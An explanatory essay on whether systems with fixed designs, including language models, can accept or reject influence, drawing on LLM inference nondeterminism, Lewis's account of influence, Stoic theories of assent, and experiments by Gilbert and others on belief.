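# Whether systems whose outputs are fixed by design can accept or reject influence

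## What is fixed in a designed system, and what counts as influence

People build thermostats, chess programs and language models (programs trained on text to predict how a text continues), and each system's design, stored settings and current input determine its response. Yet people describe these systems with words for judgement, saying that a chatbot "accepts" a correction, "rejects" a false premise or "gives in" to a persistent user. Philosophers of mind and action ask whether such words describe something the system does or only something its makers arranged. Most of the arguments come from a much older dispute over whether human beings can choose freely if earlier events determine later ones.

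A system accepts a claim or a request when, after some appraisal, it adopts it as a guide to what it does next. It rejects a claim or a request when it registers and appraises it but does not adopt it. Rejection therefore requires more than staying the same, since a stone also stays the same when someone argues with it. The system's standard is whatever in it determines which claims pass the appraisal.

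The claim that a designed system's outputs are fixed is less clear than it sounds. Doubts about whether such a system can accept or reject influence usually start from this claim.

### Four meanings of "fixed"

"Fixed" can mean that the output never varies, as with a program that only prints "yes", whatever anyone types. It can also mean that the rule mapping inputs and internal state to outputs never varies. A pocket calculator always follows the same rules of addition, but its answer depends on the numbers entered. A third meaning is that the rule, state and input together allow only one possible result, which makes the system deterministic. Finally, "fixed" can mean that the designer knew in advance what the output would be.

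A formula keeps most of this apart:

output = f(input, state; parameters)

The input comes from outside the system, and the state is what the system retains from earlier moments. The parameters are stored numbers, set by a designer or by training, that determine which rule the system follows. If f ignores the input and the state, the output is constant. If f and the parameters stay the same, the rule is constant even if the outputs vary. If f allows exactly one output and one next state for each combination of input, state and parameters, the system is deterministic. The formula does not include the designer's foresight, because that is a fact about the designer.

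In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a machine with a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second, an outside lever that can stop the wheel, and a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. The wheel's last position and the lever's setting determine its next position, and a short table covers every case. The table never changes, but whoever holds the lever can affect when the lamp lights. Turing's account of digital computers also includes instructions of the form "if this location in the store contains 0, go to that instruction, otherwise carry on". Such an instruction is fixed, and its purpose is to make the machine do different things in different circumstances.

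A thermostat shows how the state affects the output. Suppose the parameters are a target of 20 degrees and a margin of half a degree. The device switches the heating on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5, and leaves it unchanged in between. At exactly 20 degrees, the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming up or cooling down. The temperature and the state together determine the output. Someone who turns the dial changes a parameter and therefore changes the rule.

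A language model fits the same formula. Its parameters are its weights, often billions of numbers, which are learned in training and normally stay frozen while the model is in use. Its input is its context, the text available when it produces the next piece of output. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a single step of this process. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes from them a list of numbers, h, that represents the context for predicting the next token. Each token in the vocabulary has its own learned list, w. The model multiplies w and h entry by entry and adds up the products to get that token's score. Because h changes with the context while the w's stay frozen, the same token can score high after one text and low after another. The model then adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the computation.

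A conversation does not change a model's weights, but the weights encode a rule for responding to text, and the same rule gives different responses to different text. People sometimes overlook this and infer from the frozen weights that nothing a user types can make a difference to the model.

A thermostat's maker can tell you what it will do at every temperature, but a language model's maker has not foreseen every output. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible twenty-token continuations, and nobody looked through them in advance. Turing considered machines whose builders used a largely experimental method and so cannot satisfactorily describe how the machines work. Trained networks fit that description fairly well, since their makers choose the data and the training objective, and an automatic procedure sets the weights. Turing also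 observed that anyone who has a machine's table, initial state and input signals can predict all its later states, but a chatbot's makers do not have the input signals, which come from users after release. Even with those signals, the practical way to predict the output is usually to run the model.

| System | Does the output stay the same? | Does the rule stay the same? | Do rule, state and input settle the output? | Did the designer foresee each output? |
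|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that prints one word | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, until someone turns the dial | Yes | Yes |
| Language model in use | No | Yes, until further training | Yes, if the random numbers and the order of the arithmetic count as part of the state | No |

### Why the same prompt can give different text

The long entry in the last row needs explaining because a chatbot asked the same question twice will probably give different answers. Much of this variation is deliberate. The model turns its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, and a further step, the decoder, usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours high-scoring tokens. At temperature zero, the decoder always picks the token with the highest score.

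The draws themselves are only random in a manner of speaking. They come from a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers with no visible pattern. Hydari and Iqbal accordingly describe the same step in two ways:

Y ~ D(P(· | S))

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

Here S is the situation of the system, P gives the probabilities of the tokens, D is the decoding procedure and Y is the resulting text. In the first line, Y is a sample from a distribution. In the second, R is the state of the random number generator, and fixing R along with the weights, context, decoder and numerical environment determines Y. Both lines describe the same program. Turing recognized that such cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because a machine whose choices depend on the digits of pi behaves much like one that throws a die. He added that people sometimes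 say a machine with a random element has free will, though he would not use that phrase himself.

According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the usual recipe for repeatable results, zero temperature plus a fixed seed, fails in practice. Many engineers have assumed that a model at temperature zero is deterministic, producing one text for each prompt, and Porter (2024) relied on the same assumption in *Moral Agency in Silico*. The study put moral dilemmas to four models (ChatGPT-4, o1-Preview, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus) to find out whether deterministic systems can show the capacities that matter for free will. Porter held that architecture, training data and prompt entirely determine the output, and that a model at temperature zero "consistently produces the same output" for a given prompt and configuration.

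The clearest measurement is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with the temperature set to zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, Feynman's birthplace became "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in the other 8, and the texts diverged further after that.

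This happens because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order depends on how the software splits up its sums, which is affected by the number of requests the server handles together. As this number varies, so can the last digits of the scores. A popular explanation is that a graphics processor's many cores may finish their share of a sum in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this isn't the cause, since a processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns the same bits every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains that a difference in the last digits can change the chosen token only where the two best scores nearly tie.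 When a token does change, every later token builds on it.

The server is deterministic in that it returns the same answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests. Each user still sees unexplained variation, because the answers also depend on other users' requests, which are not part of what that user typed. According to *LLM-42* (2026), each request uses only its own inputs, and the rest of the batch affects the result only by changing how partial sums are grouped. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs.

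Engineers can remove the variation by using routines that keep the order of the additions the same at every batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 of the Feynman texts came out identical. The routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) brought the method to a second widely used serving program. Most users don't need repeatability, and *LLM-42* proposes enforcing it only for requests that do, such as safety audits.

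Porter's claim is therefore right about the computation but wrong about the relation between prompt and text. For the same prompt to produce the same text, more things must be held constant than Porter lists, and a researcher using a commercial service controls only some of them. If the model also searches the web or consults a database, the content it retrieves must stay the same too, and fixing the seed doesn't ensure that. Porter's philosophical case probably depends very little on this. Changes in batch size when a server is busy are unrelated to the moral dilemma in the prompt and give no reason to think the model is freer.

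### Influence, and what acceptance adds to it

But the busy server affects the text, and so does the prompt. A definition of influence has to cover both before anyone can ask which influences a system might accept.

The philosopher David Lewis defined influence while revising his theory of causation in *Causation as Influence* (2000). In his account, one event influences another if there is a substantial range of slightly different ways the first could have happened, and at least some of them would have changed the second. How, when and whether the effect happens depends on how, when and whether the cause does. In his example, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers hear both and advance. They would still have advanced if either officer had stayed silent, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no difference between the officers. Changing the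 orders does show a difference. If only the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, but if only the sergeant had, they would still have advanced, because they obey the superior officer. The major therefore influences what they do, and the sergeant has almost no influence.

Influence on this definition comes in degrees. Lewis allows that a distant planet's gravity makes a minute difference to the flight of a thrown stone, and that we are entitled to neglect it. Server load has a similarly small influence on the output. Changing the prompt can have a very large influence, as when a user asks about Marie Curie instead of Feynman and the whole text changes.

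Lewis limited his analysis to deterministic laws, though he suspected that the actual world requires a probabilistic one. For a language model that samples its words, one can test for influence by holding the random numbers constant and varying the claim, or by comparing the probabilities of the possible replies with and without it. Philosophers also disagree about whether causation consists in influence, and Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, is one critic of that view. That dispute need not be settled here, because the present question requires only the pattern of dependence.

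Influence in this sense does not imply acceptance. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and it replies that the capital is Canberra, not Sydney. The user's claim strongly influenced that reply. Without the claim, the chatbot would not have made a correction, and if the user had said "Melbourne", the correction would have named Melbourne instead. The fact that whatever a model is told changes its output therefore does not show that the model accepts whatever it is told.

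Influence on a system's state also differs from influence on its action. If a sergeant shouts "Retreat!" while a major shouts "Advance!", the sergeant's order affects what the soldiers hear but not which way they march. If they weigh it against the major's rank before setting it aside, they have rejected it. Rejection requires some influence on the system's state, because otherwise the system would not have registered anything, but the resulting action may be the same as it would have been without that influence.

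A worked case makes the distinctions exact. A program plans routes for delivery drivers. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a certain bridge is closed, and it adopts the claim, and sends drivers another way, once the probability rises above 0.9. When a report of a closure comes in, the program looks up the likelihood ratio for that kind of source, meaning how many times likelier such a report is if the bridge is closed than if it is open. It then applies Bayes' rule in its odds form:

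new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.25, or one to four. If the first report comes from an account that announces a closure every morning whatever the state of the bridge, its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.2. If it comes instead from a passing driver, with a ratio of 9, the odds rise to 2.25 and the probability to 0.69. That report has affected the program a good deal, but the program has not adopted the claim and still sends drivers over the bridge. If the highway authority reports the closure, with a ratio of 99, the odds rise to 24.75 and the probability to 0.96, and the program adopts the claim. The threshold of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9, so from this starting point a single report needs a ratio above 36 for the program to adopt the claim.

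The worthless report left the program's probability at 0.2. A program with a broken network connection would also have stayed at 0.2, but it would not have rejected the report, because the report would never have reached it. The two programs differ in how they would have responded to other reports. A notice from the highway authority in the same slot would have raised the working program's figure to 0.96, while no report would have changed the disconnected program's figure. So by Lewis's test the worthless report still belongs to a pattern of influence, even though deleting it would not have changed the probability. An unmoved system should show at least this pattern before we say that it rejects influence.

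A claim that the program does not adopt at first can still affect what it adopts later. If a second driver independently reports the closure after the first, the odds rise from 2.25 to 20.25 and the probability rises to 0.95, so the program adopts a claim it would not have adopted on either report alone.

### Two arguments for a negative answer

The route planner registers a claim, checks it against a standard and acts on the result. A sceptic can agree with all of this and still hold that the planner doesn't really accept or reject reports, because something is missing. There are two main candidates for what is missing.

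One is an alternative. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, puts the worry in terms of a fork in the road, which a system running on deterministic algorithms would never face. List does not share the conclusion. Spelled out for acceptance, the argument runs:

1. The complete state and input of a deterministic system at one time allow only one next state and output.
2. So when such a system adopts a claim, it could not have declined that claim at that moment, and when it declines one, it could not have adopted it.
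3. To accept or reject a claim is to take one of at least two courses that are open at the time.
4. So a deterministic system neither accepts nor rejects anything.

In the first premise, "fixed" means only "determined". The argument is about whether the program could have treated the same report differently, so showing that the route planner's outputs vary with the reports does not answer the premise. Random sampling does not help much either. A planner that threw a die before each verdict would escape the first premise, but the die would settle the verdict regardless of the evidence. The argument depends mainly on the third premise and the word "open". Compatibilists, who hold that free choice can exist in a deterministic world, read "open" in a way that determinism does not exclude.

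The other candidate is ownership of the standard. Porter mentions the worry that an AI system's values may be no more than a reflection of goals that human beings encoded. As an argument:

1. Whether a system adopts a claim depends on the standard it applies.
2. The system's designer gave it that standard, either directly or by choosing how to train it.
3. A system accepts or rejects a claim on its own account only if the standard it applies is its own.
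4. A standard that someone else gave to a system is not the system's own.
5. So the system does not accept or reject on its own account; it carries out a verdict that belongs to its designer.

The route planner seems vulnerable to the objection that its standard belongs to its programmer. Its standard consists only of Bayes' rule and numbers that somebody typed in: the 0.9, the starting figure of 0.2 and the ratio for each kind of source. The objection doesn't depend on determinism, because the programmer would still have set the 0.9 if the program included a random element.

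The second premise is harder to defend for a trained model, because its makers often cannot state the standard that training produced or predict its verdicts. But they did produce it, and a defender of the argument will reply that this is enough. Opponents instead attack the fourth premise, arguing that where a standard came from does not settle whose it is now. They have reason to, because nobody chose everything that shaped their own character either. List observes that human beings would not have free will if it required control over everything that formed their personality, preferences and beliefs.

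## The Stoic account of assent in a determined world

The Stoics, a school of Greek and later Roman philosophers founded by Zeno of Citium (334–262 BCE), held that earlier causes settle everything that happens, including every human decision. They also held that people accept some of the things that appear to them and refuse others, and that this makes them answerable for what they do. Their view of human beings conflicts with the argument from alternatives, according to which a deterministic system neither accepts nor rejects anything. O'Keefe (2016), in *The Stoics on Fate and Freedom*, considers the Stoic theory the first clearly compatibilist one we know of.

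Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, derives the Stoics' determinism from the claims that everything has a cause and that each set of causes and other causal factors can have only one effect. The Stoics also took fate to be the plan of a god whose mind pervades the world and who, as O'Keefe explains, built every later event into the world's organisation from the start. On this view, human beings are designed systems whose maker foresaw every output.

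Most of the theory goes back to Chrysippus (c. 280–206 BCE), the third head of the school. Ancient writers credit him with more than 705 books, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus*, none survives. Scholars reconstruct his views from about 475 fragments and from later authors, several of them hostile.

### From impression to action

The Stoics explained action in terms of impression, assent and impulse. An impression is the way something appears to the mind. Zeno compared it to the mark a signet ring leaves in wax. Chrysippus objected that a second stamp would wipe out the first, whereas the mind takes in many things at once and keeps them. He compared the mind instead to air, which can carry several voices at the same time. In adult humans, an impression also has content that a sentence can express, such as "this is an apple, and I ought to eat it".

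Assent is the mind's acceptance of an impression's content as true, which the mind can also refuse or withhold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Philosophy of Mind*, separating assent from the impression gave the Stoics a plausible way to explain how someone can entertain a thought without accepting it. The impression influences the person's state, and a person who refuses assent has registered that influence and rejected it. Impulse is the mind's movement towards action, and the body follows unless an obstacle stops it.

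O'Keefe gives the example of a hungry person who sees a basket of chicken nuggets and has the impression that eating them is a good idea. Someone who thinks factory farming is wrong will refuse assent to that impression and leave the nuggets alone. Chrysippus, who believed that pigs exist to be eaten, would assent to it and eat them.

The three stages may not be separate events. Sakezles, in *Aristotle and Chrysippus on the Psychology of Human Action*, finds no text that clearly puts assent before impulse in time. The ancient anthologist Stobaeus reports that every impulse is an act of assent, but that the two have different objects. A person assents to a whole proposition, "I ought to eat the apple", while the impulse is directed at a part of it, "to eat the apple". Sakezles suggests that a single response may have both aspects.

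Assent doesn't require deliberation either. Braicovich (2009), in *Asentimiento y "lo que dependen de nosotros"*, notes that the Stoics' ideal wise person always deliberates before assenting, but that everybody else often assents without deliberating. A man who hears an insult and immediately throws a punch has assented to the thought that he ought to retaliate, even though he never considered it. By contrast, his heart may race at an oncoming truck without his assenting to anything.

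Animals have impressions and impulses too. A hungry dog sees meat, the sight arouses an impulse, and the dog runs to the meat. The Stoics said that the dog moves itself, unlike a log, which moves only when something moves it. But the dog lacks reason, which lets an adult human judge the impression before acting. The Stoics connected reason with language and with thoughts that have the structure of sentences, so they did not count clever behaviour as proof of it. They attributed a spider's web, for example, to an inborn impulse. Ancient reports differ on whether the Stoics thought children acquire reason at seven or at fourteen.

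The evidence for this boundary is less clear than the theory, because some ancient reports attribute assent to animals as well. Braicovich treats this as a problem that an interpretation of the Stoics has to explain. The distinction between responding to an appearance and judging it is still useful, whichever creatures fall on each side.

The Stoics held that an object seen in ideal conditions can produce an impression so clear that it compels assent, and some of them made such impressions the test of truth. They still counted the compelled response as assent. If they were right, at least one kind of acceptance does not require the ability to refuse.

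### The cylinder and the cone

Critics replied that if fate directs everything, people do wrong because of fate and do not deserve punishment. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius reports this objection and Chrysippus's answer in *Noctes Atticae* (*Attic Nights*, book 7, chapter 2, in Rolfe's 1927 translation). If you push a stone cylinder on a steep slope, you start its descent, but it keeps rolling because of its form and its tendency to roll, not because of you. In the same way, Chrysippus argues, fate sets things in motion, but each person's will and cast of mind govern what that person does.

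Cicero gives a fuller version of the cylinder comparison in *De Fato* 41–43 (*On Fate*, translated by Rackham, 1942), where he applies it directly to assent. Assent needs an impression to prompt it, just as a cylinder needs a push to start rolling. But whoever pushes the cylinder gives it, in the translation Sakezles quotes, "its beginning of motion but not its capacity for rolling". Likewise, an impression stamps its image on the mind, and assent then moves by its own force and nature.

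Cicero's version adds a second object to the cylinder, which English translators usually call a spinning top. The Spanish translation that Braicovich quotes calls it a cone, and includes the detail that the cylinder rolls in a straight line while the cone goes round in a circle. The two objects take different paths when pushed in the same way, so the push cannot explain the difference. Sakezles applies this to an honest person and a dishonest person who each find a wallet full of money and respond differently to it.

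Lewis's test for influence, which is to vary one factor and see whether the result changes, separates the effects of the push and the shape. Pushing the cylinder earlier or harder changes when it starts and how fast it moves, while changing its shape alters its path. Both factors influence the motion, so someone who knew only about the push could not predict where the object would end up.

Chrysippus used the example to block the inference that, because our assent is caused by impressions that come from outside and are not in our power, our assent is not in our power either. He divided causes into "complete and primary" ones, which are enough on their own to bring about their effects, and "auxiliary and proximate" ones, which need something else to work with. When he said that everything happens through fate by prior causes, he meant auxiliary causes. An impression is only an auxiliary cause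 of assent, because the mind that receives it has to contribute something. If it were a complete cause, assent would be outside our power too.

Scholars disagree about how to classify the mind's own contribution in this scheme. On the standard reading, which Sakezles sets out, the outside trigger is the auxiliary and proximate cause, and the thing's own nature is the complete and primary cause. Susanne Bobzien, a historian of ancient philosophy, argues that trigger and nature are both auxiliary causes. They have to cooperate, and neither makes the action necessary, although the agent's nature is mainly responsible for it. According to Bobzien, Chrysippus's point was that human actions have no complete and primary causes. Sakezles finds her case convincing. The cylinder example gives it some support, since a cylinder's shape is not enough to make it roll without a push.

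It is also unclear whether the cylinder's shape corresponds to a person's act of assent, which Cicero describes as moving by its own force, or to the character that explains why they assent as they do. The version in Gellius supports the second reading because it appeals to the individual quality of each mind. On either reading, the response depends on the responder as well as the trigger, so a determined mind does not merely pass on whatever reaches it.

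### Why "up to us" did not require an alternative

Translators render the Greek phrase *eph' hēmin* as "up to us" or "in our power." Aristotle had written that where it is in our power to act, it is also in our power not to act. The Stoics dropped this condition and defined what is up to us as whatever comes about through us, meaning through our own impulse and assent. A stone falls because of its weight and fire heats because of its own heat, while a person acts because they have assented. Sakezles warns that only one ancient text, written by an opponent, attributes this redefinition to the Stoics, but she accepts it as true to the spirit of Chrysippus's view.

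One Stoic argument that praise does not depend on the ability to do otherwise starts from virtue. O'Keefe illustrates it with a father who has promised his daughter cake if she finishes her dinner. If there were even a small chance that he would lie about the cake and keep it for himself, he would not be fully virtuous. A fully virtuous father cannot break the promise, yet he deserves praise for keeping it. The Roman Stoic Seneca distinguished a man who is forced to act from a man who "cannot not want to", and only the forced man has lost control of what he does.

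An opponent may answer that the father could break the promise but never will. The Stoics thought that such an ability would be a defect in him. They did accept that some things that never happen are possible. According to Cicero, Chrysippus held that a jewel can break even if it never will. A jewel kept in its box is still fragile, and the father is likewise physically able to hide a cake. Modern compatibilists have emphasized abilities of this kind, but the Stoics did not base responsibility on them.

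The Stoics also argued that if someone acted differently on two occasions when everything was the same, including every belief and desire, the difference would have no cause. Carneades, who later headed the rival school that Plato founded, replied that the mind's voluntary movements do have a cause, the mind itself. O'Keefe thinks the Stoics would have found this inadequate because it doesn't explain why the mind went one way instead of the other.

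Cicero approved of Chrysippus's separation of the trigger from the primary cause, but he thought that fate still makes our actions involuntary if we cannot make things turn out differently. His objection assumes that acceptance and action require an open alternative, and the Stoics had offered reasons to reject that assumption. Their example of virtue is less persuasive to anyone who doubts that people ever become so reliably virtuous. For acceptance alone, the impression that compels assent may be the better example. A person who looks up at noon and cannot help thinking that it is day has still accepted that it is day.

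### The lazy argument

Even if a determined mind can assent, its assent might make no difference to what happens. An ancient puzzle, the lazy argument, is meant to show this. In O'Keefe's version, a venomous snake has bitten you and you are wondering whether to go to hospital.

1. Either fate has settled that you will recover, or it has settled that you will not.
2. If it has settled that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you go to hospital.
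3. If it has settled that you will not recover, you will die whether or not you go.
4. So there is no point in going.

Chrysippus answered that fate settles the effort and the outcome together. If you are going to recover because you get the antivenom, fate has also settled that you will get it. It can still be true that you would die if you stayed at home. The second and third steps therefore do not follow from determinism. They would follow only if fate fixed the outcome and let everything before it vary.

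Hildebrandt mentions the ancient example of the wrestler Milo, who cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. But a patient can sometimes recover without a doctor, so she concludes that Chrysippus must have meant more than such strict requirements. Whatever factors actually bring about an outcome, including deliberation, are fated along with it. Someone with a job offer has good reason to think it through instead of tossing a coin, since thinking can lead to a better decision even when earlier causes have settled how the thinking will go.

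In a well-known Stoic image, a dog tied to a cart can trot along willingly or be dragged, but either way it ends up where the cart is going. The image seems to support the lazy argument by suggesting that our assent affects only how pleasantly we reach a fixed destination. O'Keefe argues against that reading because it contradicts Chrysippus's reply. O'Keefe takes the image to mean that nobody can defy fate, since attempts at defiance are part of fate too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Chrysippus, Bobzien doubts that Zeno or Chrysippus came up with the image and traces it to the later Roman Stoics.

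The Stoic Epictetus (c. 55–135 CE) made controlling assent a daily exercise. He taught that god has put only one thing under our control, the correct use of impressions. We don't control our health or what other people say, but we do control whether we accept that an insult has harmed us. His *Handbook* tells the student to remind himself that a disturbing impression is only an impression, and then to ask whether it concerns something that is up to him. If it doesn't, he should treat it as nothing to him. An insulted student would therefore notice the thought "this man has harmed me", observe that other people's words are not up to him, and refuse assent.

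The exercise makes sense in a determined world for the same reason as the trip to hospital. The student's training is one of the causes of his later responses. Bobzien points out, in a passage Sakezles quotes, that our assents gradually form or alter our habits and dispositions. The human "shape" is therefore partly a product of earlier responses, whereas rolling changes a cylinder's shape only through slight wear.

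### Alexander's objection and the origin of the shape

The most detailed ancient attack on this position comes from Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexander of Aphrodisias* dates him to the late second and early third centuries CE. In his *On Fate*, he asked what we would gain from deliberating if we acted the way fire heats, a stone falls and a cylinder rolls down a slope. He argued that we would necessarily do the same thing whether or not we deliberated.

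That conclusion repeats the mistake in the lazy argument. Determinism implies that a person who deliberates will reach one particular decision, but not that they would have reached it without deliberating. Hildebrandt shares the common scholarly view that many of Alexander's objections fail because he gives the Stoics' terms an Aristotelian meaning. She defends his more cautious argument that believing in fate is too risky. If the belief is false, it may make people lazy and do harm, whereas if fate is real, those who disbelieve in it will do what they were always going to do. This may be a reason not to believe in determinism, but it has no bearing on whether a determined mind can assent.

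Alexander's comparison is more damaging to the cylinder as a picture of assent. A cylinder on a slope rolls whether somebody pushes it for a good reason or a bad one, because it cannot tell them apart. The route planner, which ignores a worthless report and acts on a reliable one, is closer to what the Stoics meant by judging an impression. Chrysippus can answer that he used the cylinder to explain the division of causes and relied on his account of reason for the rest. But then that account has to show why a human response counts as assent, since a cylinder's response depends just as much on its own nature.

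The other obvious objection is that the cylinder did not make itself round. Modern readers tend to raise it at once. Bobzien, whom Sakezles follows here, sets it out as a regress. Our assents depend on our character, which depends partly on earlier assents, which depended on our character at that time. If we go back far enough, we reach the character with which we entered adulthood, which no assent of ours produced. Bobzien finds no evidence that anyone in antiquity put this objection to Chrysippus.

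Chrysippus had argued that people's natures differ because different causes have shaped them. Cicero agreed that nobody chooses to be quick or slow, but he denied that such causes also settle what we want and decide, since then nothing would be in our power. He cited the philosopher Stilpo, whose friends said he was naturally fond of drink and women but mastered both inclinations so completely through study that nobody ever saw a trace of them. Cicero credited will, effort and training. A Stoic could accept this account and add that Stilpo's effort also had causes.

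Chrysippus conceded that nature gives a mind its shape. In Gellius's account, some minds are well formed from the beginning and withstand the pressure of fate, while rough and uneducated minds fall into constant wrongdoing even under slight pressure. Chrysippus still refused to let wrongdoers use fate as an excuse, as fugitives take refuge in a shrine, because the recklessness was their own.

Bobzien defends him by comparing a person's moral starting point with their starting point in health, intelligence or musical talent. The Stoics took for granted that these are unequal and partly a matter of luck. They held adults responsible because adults have reason and act on their own assent, and they did not claim that everyone had the same chance of becoming good. A musician who owes her ear to her parents and teachers still hears a wrong note herself, and in the same way this defence supports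 the claim that a reckless man assented. It gives less support to the claim that he deserves to suffer for it.

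## Whether anyone chooses what to believe

Psychologists and philosophers have both found reasons to doubt that people choose what to believe. Epictetus told his students that refusing assent was up to them, and most people similarly assume that they can hear a claim, think it over and decide whether to believe it. A machine that can only register what its design makes it register seems to lack this freedom, but the contrast depends on people having it.

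### Descartes and Spinoza on understanding a claim

In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes divided judgement between two faculties. The intellect presents ideas, and the will affirms or denies them. A traveller who sees a tower that looks round from a distance can understand the thought "that tower is round" without affirming or denying it, and should wait until he is closer to judge. Descartes blamed error on people's habit of affirming more than they clearly understand. But he reported that when he understood something with complete clarity, he could not help judging it true, and he thought this made him no less free. The Stoics similarly held that some impressions compel assent.

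Baruch Spinoza, a Dutch philosopher of the next generation, rejected this division in his *Ethics* (1677). He argued that having an idea already involves affirming something, so ideas are not like silent pictures on a panel. If a mind contained only the idea of a winged horse, it would take the horse to be present, because it would have no reason for doubt. We disbelieve in the horse because we have other ideas that rule it out. Spinoza was a determinist, and his account of rejection includes no separate act of will. In his view, suspending judgement is just seeing that one does not understand the matter well enough.

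Descartes thought a person can understand a claim and appraise it before believing it. According to Spinoza, people believe a claim as soon as they understand it, and appraisal can only undo that belief. If acceptance means adopting a claim after appraising it, Spinoza's initial belief is more primitive than acceptance. A person would accept the claim only by appraising it and continuing to believe it.

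### Gilbert's interrupted readers

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert found a way to test the two accounts against each other. Gilbert, Krull and Malone explained it in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990) by comparing two libraries. One puts a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on everything else. The other tags only the fiction. Once the librarians have read all the books, both can tell fiction from nonfiction. If a new novel arrives and nobody has time to read it, it stays untagged. The librarian who uses two colours then doesn't know what the book is, while the librarian who tags only fiction takes it for nonfiction. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people while they assess claims should make them mistake false claims for true ones more often, but not true claims for false ones.

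In the first experiment, 35 students tried to learn nonsense words that they thought were Hopi. A screen showed sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each and then, after a pause, usually the word "true" or "false". The students had no other way to judge the sentences. On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the label appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. The second experiment used videos of smiling men, with labels indicating whether each man's happiness was real. Half of the labels came before the face, so the viewer already knew whether the smile was false when she saw it.

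| What the participants later had to identify | Correct without interruption | Correct after interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True word meanings | 55% | 58% |
| False word meanings | 55% | 35% |
| Genuine smiles | 60% | 65% |
| False smiles | 65% | 35% |

Interrupting participants made them worse at remembering that false items were false, but had little effect on their memory that true items were true. Warning viewers in advance that a smile was false did not protect them. This suggested to Gilbert and colleagues that the initial belief may not be under voluntary control. In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged sentences about it. They were more likely to judge a false sentence true if they had speed-read it moments earlier. But the samples were small, and each participant in the first two experiments saw only two interrupted false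 items.

In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) tested whether the effect extended to more serious decisions. According to Marsh and Yang (2017), participants played a judge and read robbery reports that mixed true and false statements, with the colour of the print showing which were which. Some readers also had to watch the screen for a particular digit. *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?*, an essay that summarizes the results, reports that these distracted readers recommended average prison terms of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 5.83 years when they made it look milder. For readers without the extra task, the averages were 7.03 and 6.03 years. The false statements therefore had much more effect on distracted readers.

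### Guessing, plausibility and being unsure

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that Gilbert's results depended on statements that tell people little when false. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor, for example, tells you almost nothing, because it could still be anything else. They showed 20 students photographs of people with statements about them. Some of the statements would be informative if false, such as "This person owns a television", since most people own one. Interruption made the students misremember false statements as true only when knowing the statement was false told them little.

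In their second experiment, 16 students read a statement about a person and then quickly judged whether a string of letters was an English word. People recognize a word faster when something they have just read brings it to mind. After reading that a person "thinks that things turn out for the best", for example, the students might see "optimist". They recognized such words in an average of 626 milliseconds when the statement was labelled "true", 698 when they did not yet know whether it was true, and 721 when it was labelled "false". If understanding a statement meant believing it, the students should have recognized the words as quickly after unlabelled statements as after true ones.

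In *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, Street and Richardson (2015) had participants judge whether people were lying. Those who had to answer either "true" or "false" from the start leaned towards "true" at first, but this bias disappeared when participants could also say that they were unsure. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, repeated the comparison using Gilbert's interrupting tone, with 82 students and silent clips of people speaking. When the students had to choose between truth and lie, interruption raised the share of "truth" answers from 47% to 56%. When they could also answer "unsure", "truth" made up 48% of the other answers without interruption and 51% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Street and Kingstone conclude that uncertain people make an informed guess, and usually guess "true" because most people tell the truth most of the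 time. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to guess that they are lying.

Guessing can produce results that look Spinozan. Suppose that interruption lowers the share of labels a reader remembers from 50% to 20%, equally for true and false items, and that a reader who has forgotten a label guesses "true" four times out of five. Correct answers then fall from 90% to 84% for true items and from 60% to 36% for false ones. Interruption seems to have harmed mainly memory for the "false" labels, although it harmed memory for both kinds equally.

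Gilbert and colleagues had considered this objection. Their students did not hesitate longer over interrupted items, and when they wrongly thought they had seen a new sentence before, they called it false more often than true. A constant bias towards answering "true" would also have made students more accurate on true items than on false ones when they were not interrupted, but in the Hopi experiment they scored 55% on both. Guessing is a serious alternative explanation, but it does not fit that experiment neatly.

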